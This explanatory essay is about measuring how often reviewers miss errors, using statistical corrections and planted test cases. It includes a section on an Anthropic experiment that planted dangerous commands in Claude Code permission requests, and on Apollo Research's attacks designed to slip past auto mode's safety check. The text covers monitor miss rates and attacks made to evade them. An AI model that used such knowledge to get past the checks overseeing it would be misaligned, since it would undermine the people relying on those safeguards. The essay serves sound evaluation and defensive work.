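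A good analyst makes the estimate more precise. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, gives its variance as (1 − *n*/*N*) × *S*²/*n*, where *S*² is the variance of the analyst's errors. The analyst was wrong about 3 of the 20 orders, so the margin of error is about ±14 orders, compared with about ±20 from the releases alone. Without the analyst, the wholesaler would have to release about 31 orders to get the same precision. The 11 extra releases would cost about £5,700 at the earlier rate of loss, whereas the analyst's 100 judgements would take about 24 hours if each took as long as those in the cardiac-arrest study.

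### Older and newer versions of the same idea

Medical statisticians use a version called the Begg–Greenes correction. It divides cases by the cheap judgement and applies the observed failure rate within each group:

- 70 × 12/15 + 30 × 0/5 = 56 bad orders

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* shows how large the correction can be. In its invented example, 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these patients and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 per cent. Scaling each group's results up to all 500 patients gives about 67 of 117, or 57 per cent.

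Prediction-powered inference is a recent version of this method for machine-learning predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extend the method from averages to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients, in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Mozer shows that for an average, the formula is identical to the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians published in 1976. A refinement multiplies the predictions by a weight, which shrinks towards zero if the predictions are useless. In the wholesaler's example, the best weight is 0.8 and the estimate becomes 56, the same as the Begg–Greenes result.

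All of these methods assume that the unobserved results are missing at random, which random release guarantees. The analyst must also judge every order before seeing any results, or the correction will be too small.

Comparing two clerks requires a separate correction for each. Suppose the analyst overestimates defaults by 10 percentage points among one clerk's blocks and estimates them accurately among the other's. A single correction for both would leave a false difference of 10 points between the clerks, and Mozer proves that collecting more results would not remove it. A false difference can also appear if an AI model makes the judgements and its provider updates it partway through.

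When there are few results, a single one can change the estimate substantially. None of the five released orders that the analyst approved went unpaid, so the Begg–Greenes correction estimates that none of the 30 orders in that group were bad. But zero unpaid orders out of five would not be very surprising even if as many as 12 of the 30 were bad, so the margin of 14 orders is probably too narrow. In the cancer example, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the scan's estimated catch rate from 77 to 87 per cent. The wholesaler could reduce the problem by releasing 10 orders from each of the analyst's groups and weighting the results by group size.

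If an organisation can't safely obtain any true results, it has no way to correct its experts. Planted cases avoid this problem because the organisation knows the right answer before the reviewer sees the case.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what it described to them as a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment, approving or rejecting its permission requests. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it was harmless. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

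The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

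Requiring both the testers and auto mode to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed, where a second check was most needed.

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Tiredness or habit could explain the decline, but testers who got that far may also have been quicker and less careful from the start. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU already limits airport security staff to 20 minutes of examining X-ray images at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over that period.

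The difference between 13.6 and 89 per cent is far too large to be due to chance, but it may not be the same in ordinary work. The testers had no project to lose, which probably made them less careful than someone working on a live database, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making auto mode the default.

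The experiment also reports only how many harmful commands each side caught. A reviewer who rejected every request would have scored 100 per cent, so a fair comparison needs to include harmless commands and count how many each side blocked.

Anthropic commissioned a different test from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the attacks to strengthen auto mode, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened version caught about half of the unseen attacks that auto mode had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic warns against treating 7 per cent as the miss rate in real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to get past the check.

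### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have planted test cases in ordinary work for many years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener, the security officer who examines the image, presses a button when something looks suspicious, and the software immediately shows whether the threat was fake.

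Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these planted images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Reliability, in this context, is the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance instead of luck. It rises with the number of images according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

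- reliability with *k* images = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of a single image. In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which implies that *r* was about 0.02. One planted command per tester, as in Anthropic's experiment, can therefore measure a large group but gives almost no information about any one person.

Buser and colleagues recommend about 100 images per screener for a first indication, and more if a low score has consequences such as compulsory training. By the last six months, a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images, because screeners were catching so many of the fakes that their scores had become too similar to tell apart. They may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the stored images.

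The researchers also had results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more fake images also did better in these tests, so the planted images measured a real skill. But screeners found 79 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for the fake images. An airport can use planted images to compare screeners, but the average score will overstate the share of real prohibited items they would find.

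Planted images can be easier to spot if they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found visible flaws in about one image in six, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in a tray. They showed 600 planted images to 83 screeners and estimated that removing this misalignment would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent.

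Planted cases can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, fake threats appeared in 2.9 per cent of bags, far more often than real bombs do. The high frequency is partly deliberate, because the fakes keep screeners alert. But a catch rate measured with frequent fakes may be higher than it would be without them.

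### Choosing which errors to plant

A catch rate from planted cases applies only to the kind of error that was planted. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI-generated ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29 per cent of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41 per cent at three points and 55 per cent at four. The same experts could therefore look careless or competent depending on the size of the planted errors. They also wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings.

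Some kinds of error are hard for all reviewers to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak had made each of the seven missed errors by deleting information from a paper. A test that planted only false statements would not have revealed this weakness. Litvak accepts that nobody knows how closely the 100 errors resemble those in real papers.

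The wholesaler could plant old orders under new customer names, since it knows which of the originals went unpaid. But clerks approved nearly all of those unpaid orders, so they are the bad orders that clerks find hardest to recognise, and a test using them would make the catch rate look too low. Adding the 12 released orders that went unpaid would help, because clerks had blocked those. The order system would also have to keep planted orders out of the warehouse and the monthly figures.

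Assessing each clerk would take time. If a clerk reviews 500 orders a month and 3 per cent of them are planted, the clerk will need about seven months to review 100 planted orders.

### Why planted cases can't show how often real errors occur

The test's designer chooses how many errors to plant, so that number doesn't indicate how common real errors are. Suppose Claude Code users would also miss 86.4 per cent of real dangerous commands. For every 100,000 requests, they would approve about 86 dangerous commands if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, but only about one if one in 100,000 is. Anthropic's experiment would produce the same 13.6 per cent catch rate in both cases, so it can't show how many of the approvals behind the 97 per cent approval rate were mistakes.

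The wholesaler can also estimate how many bad orders the assistant recommended, because it eventually sees the ones its clerks miss. If the clerks catch 55 per cent of planted bad orders and do equally well on real ones, the 45 unpaid orders are the 45 per cent they missed, and the total is about 100. If the planted orders were easier and the true catch rate is 40 per cent, the total is about 75. An organisation that never discovers what its reviewers missed can't make even this rough estimate.
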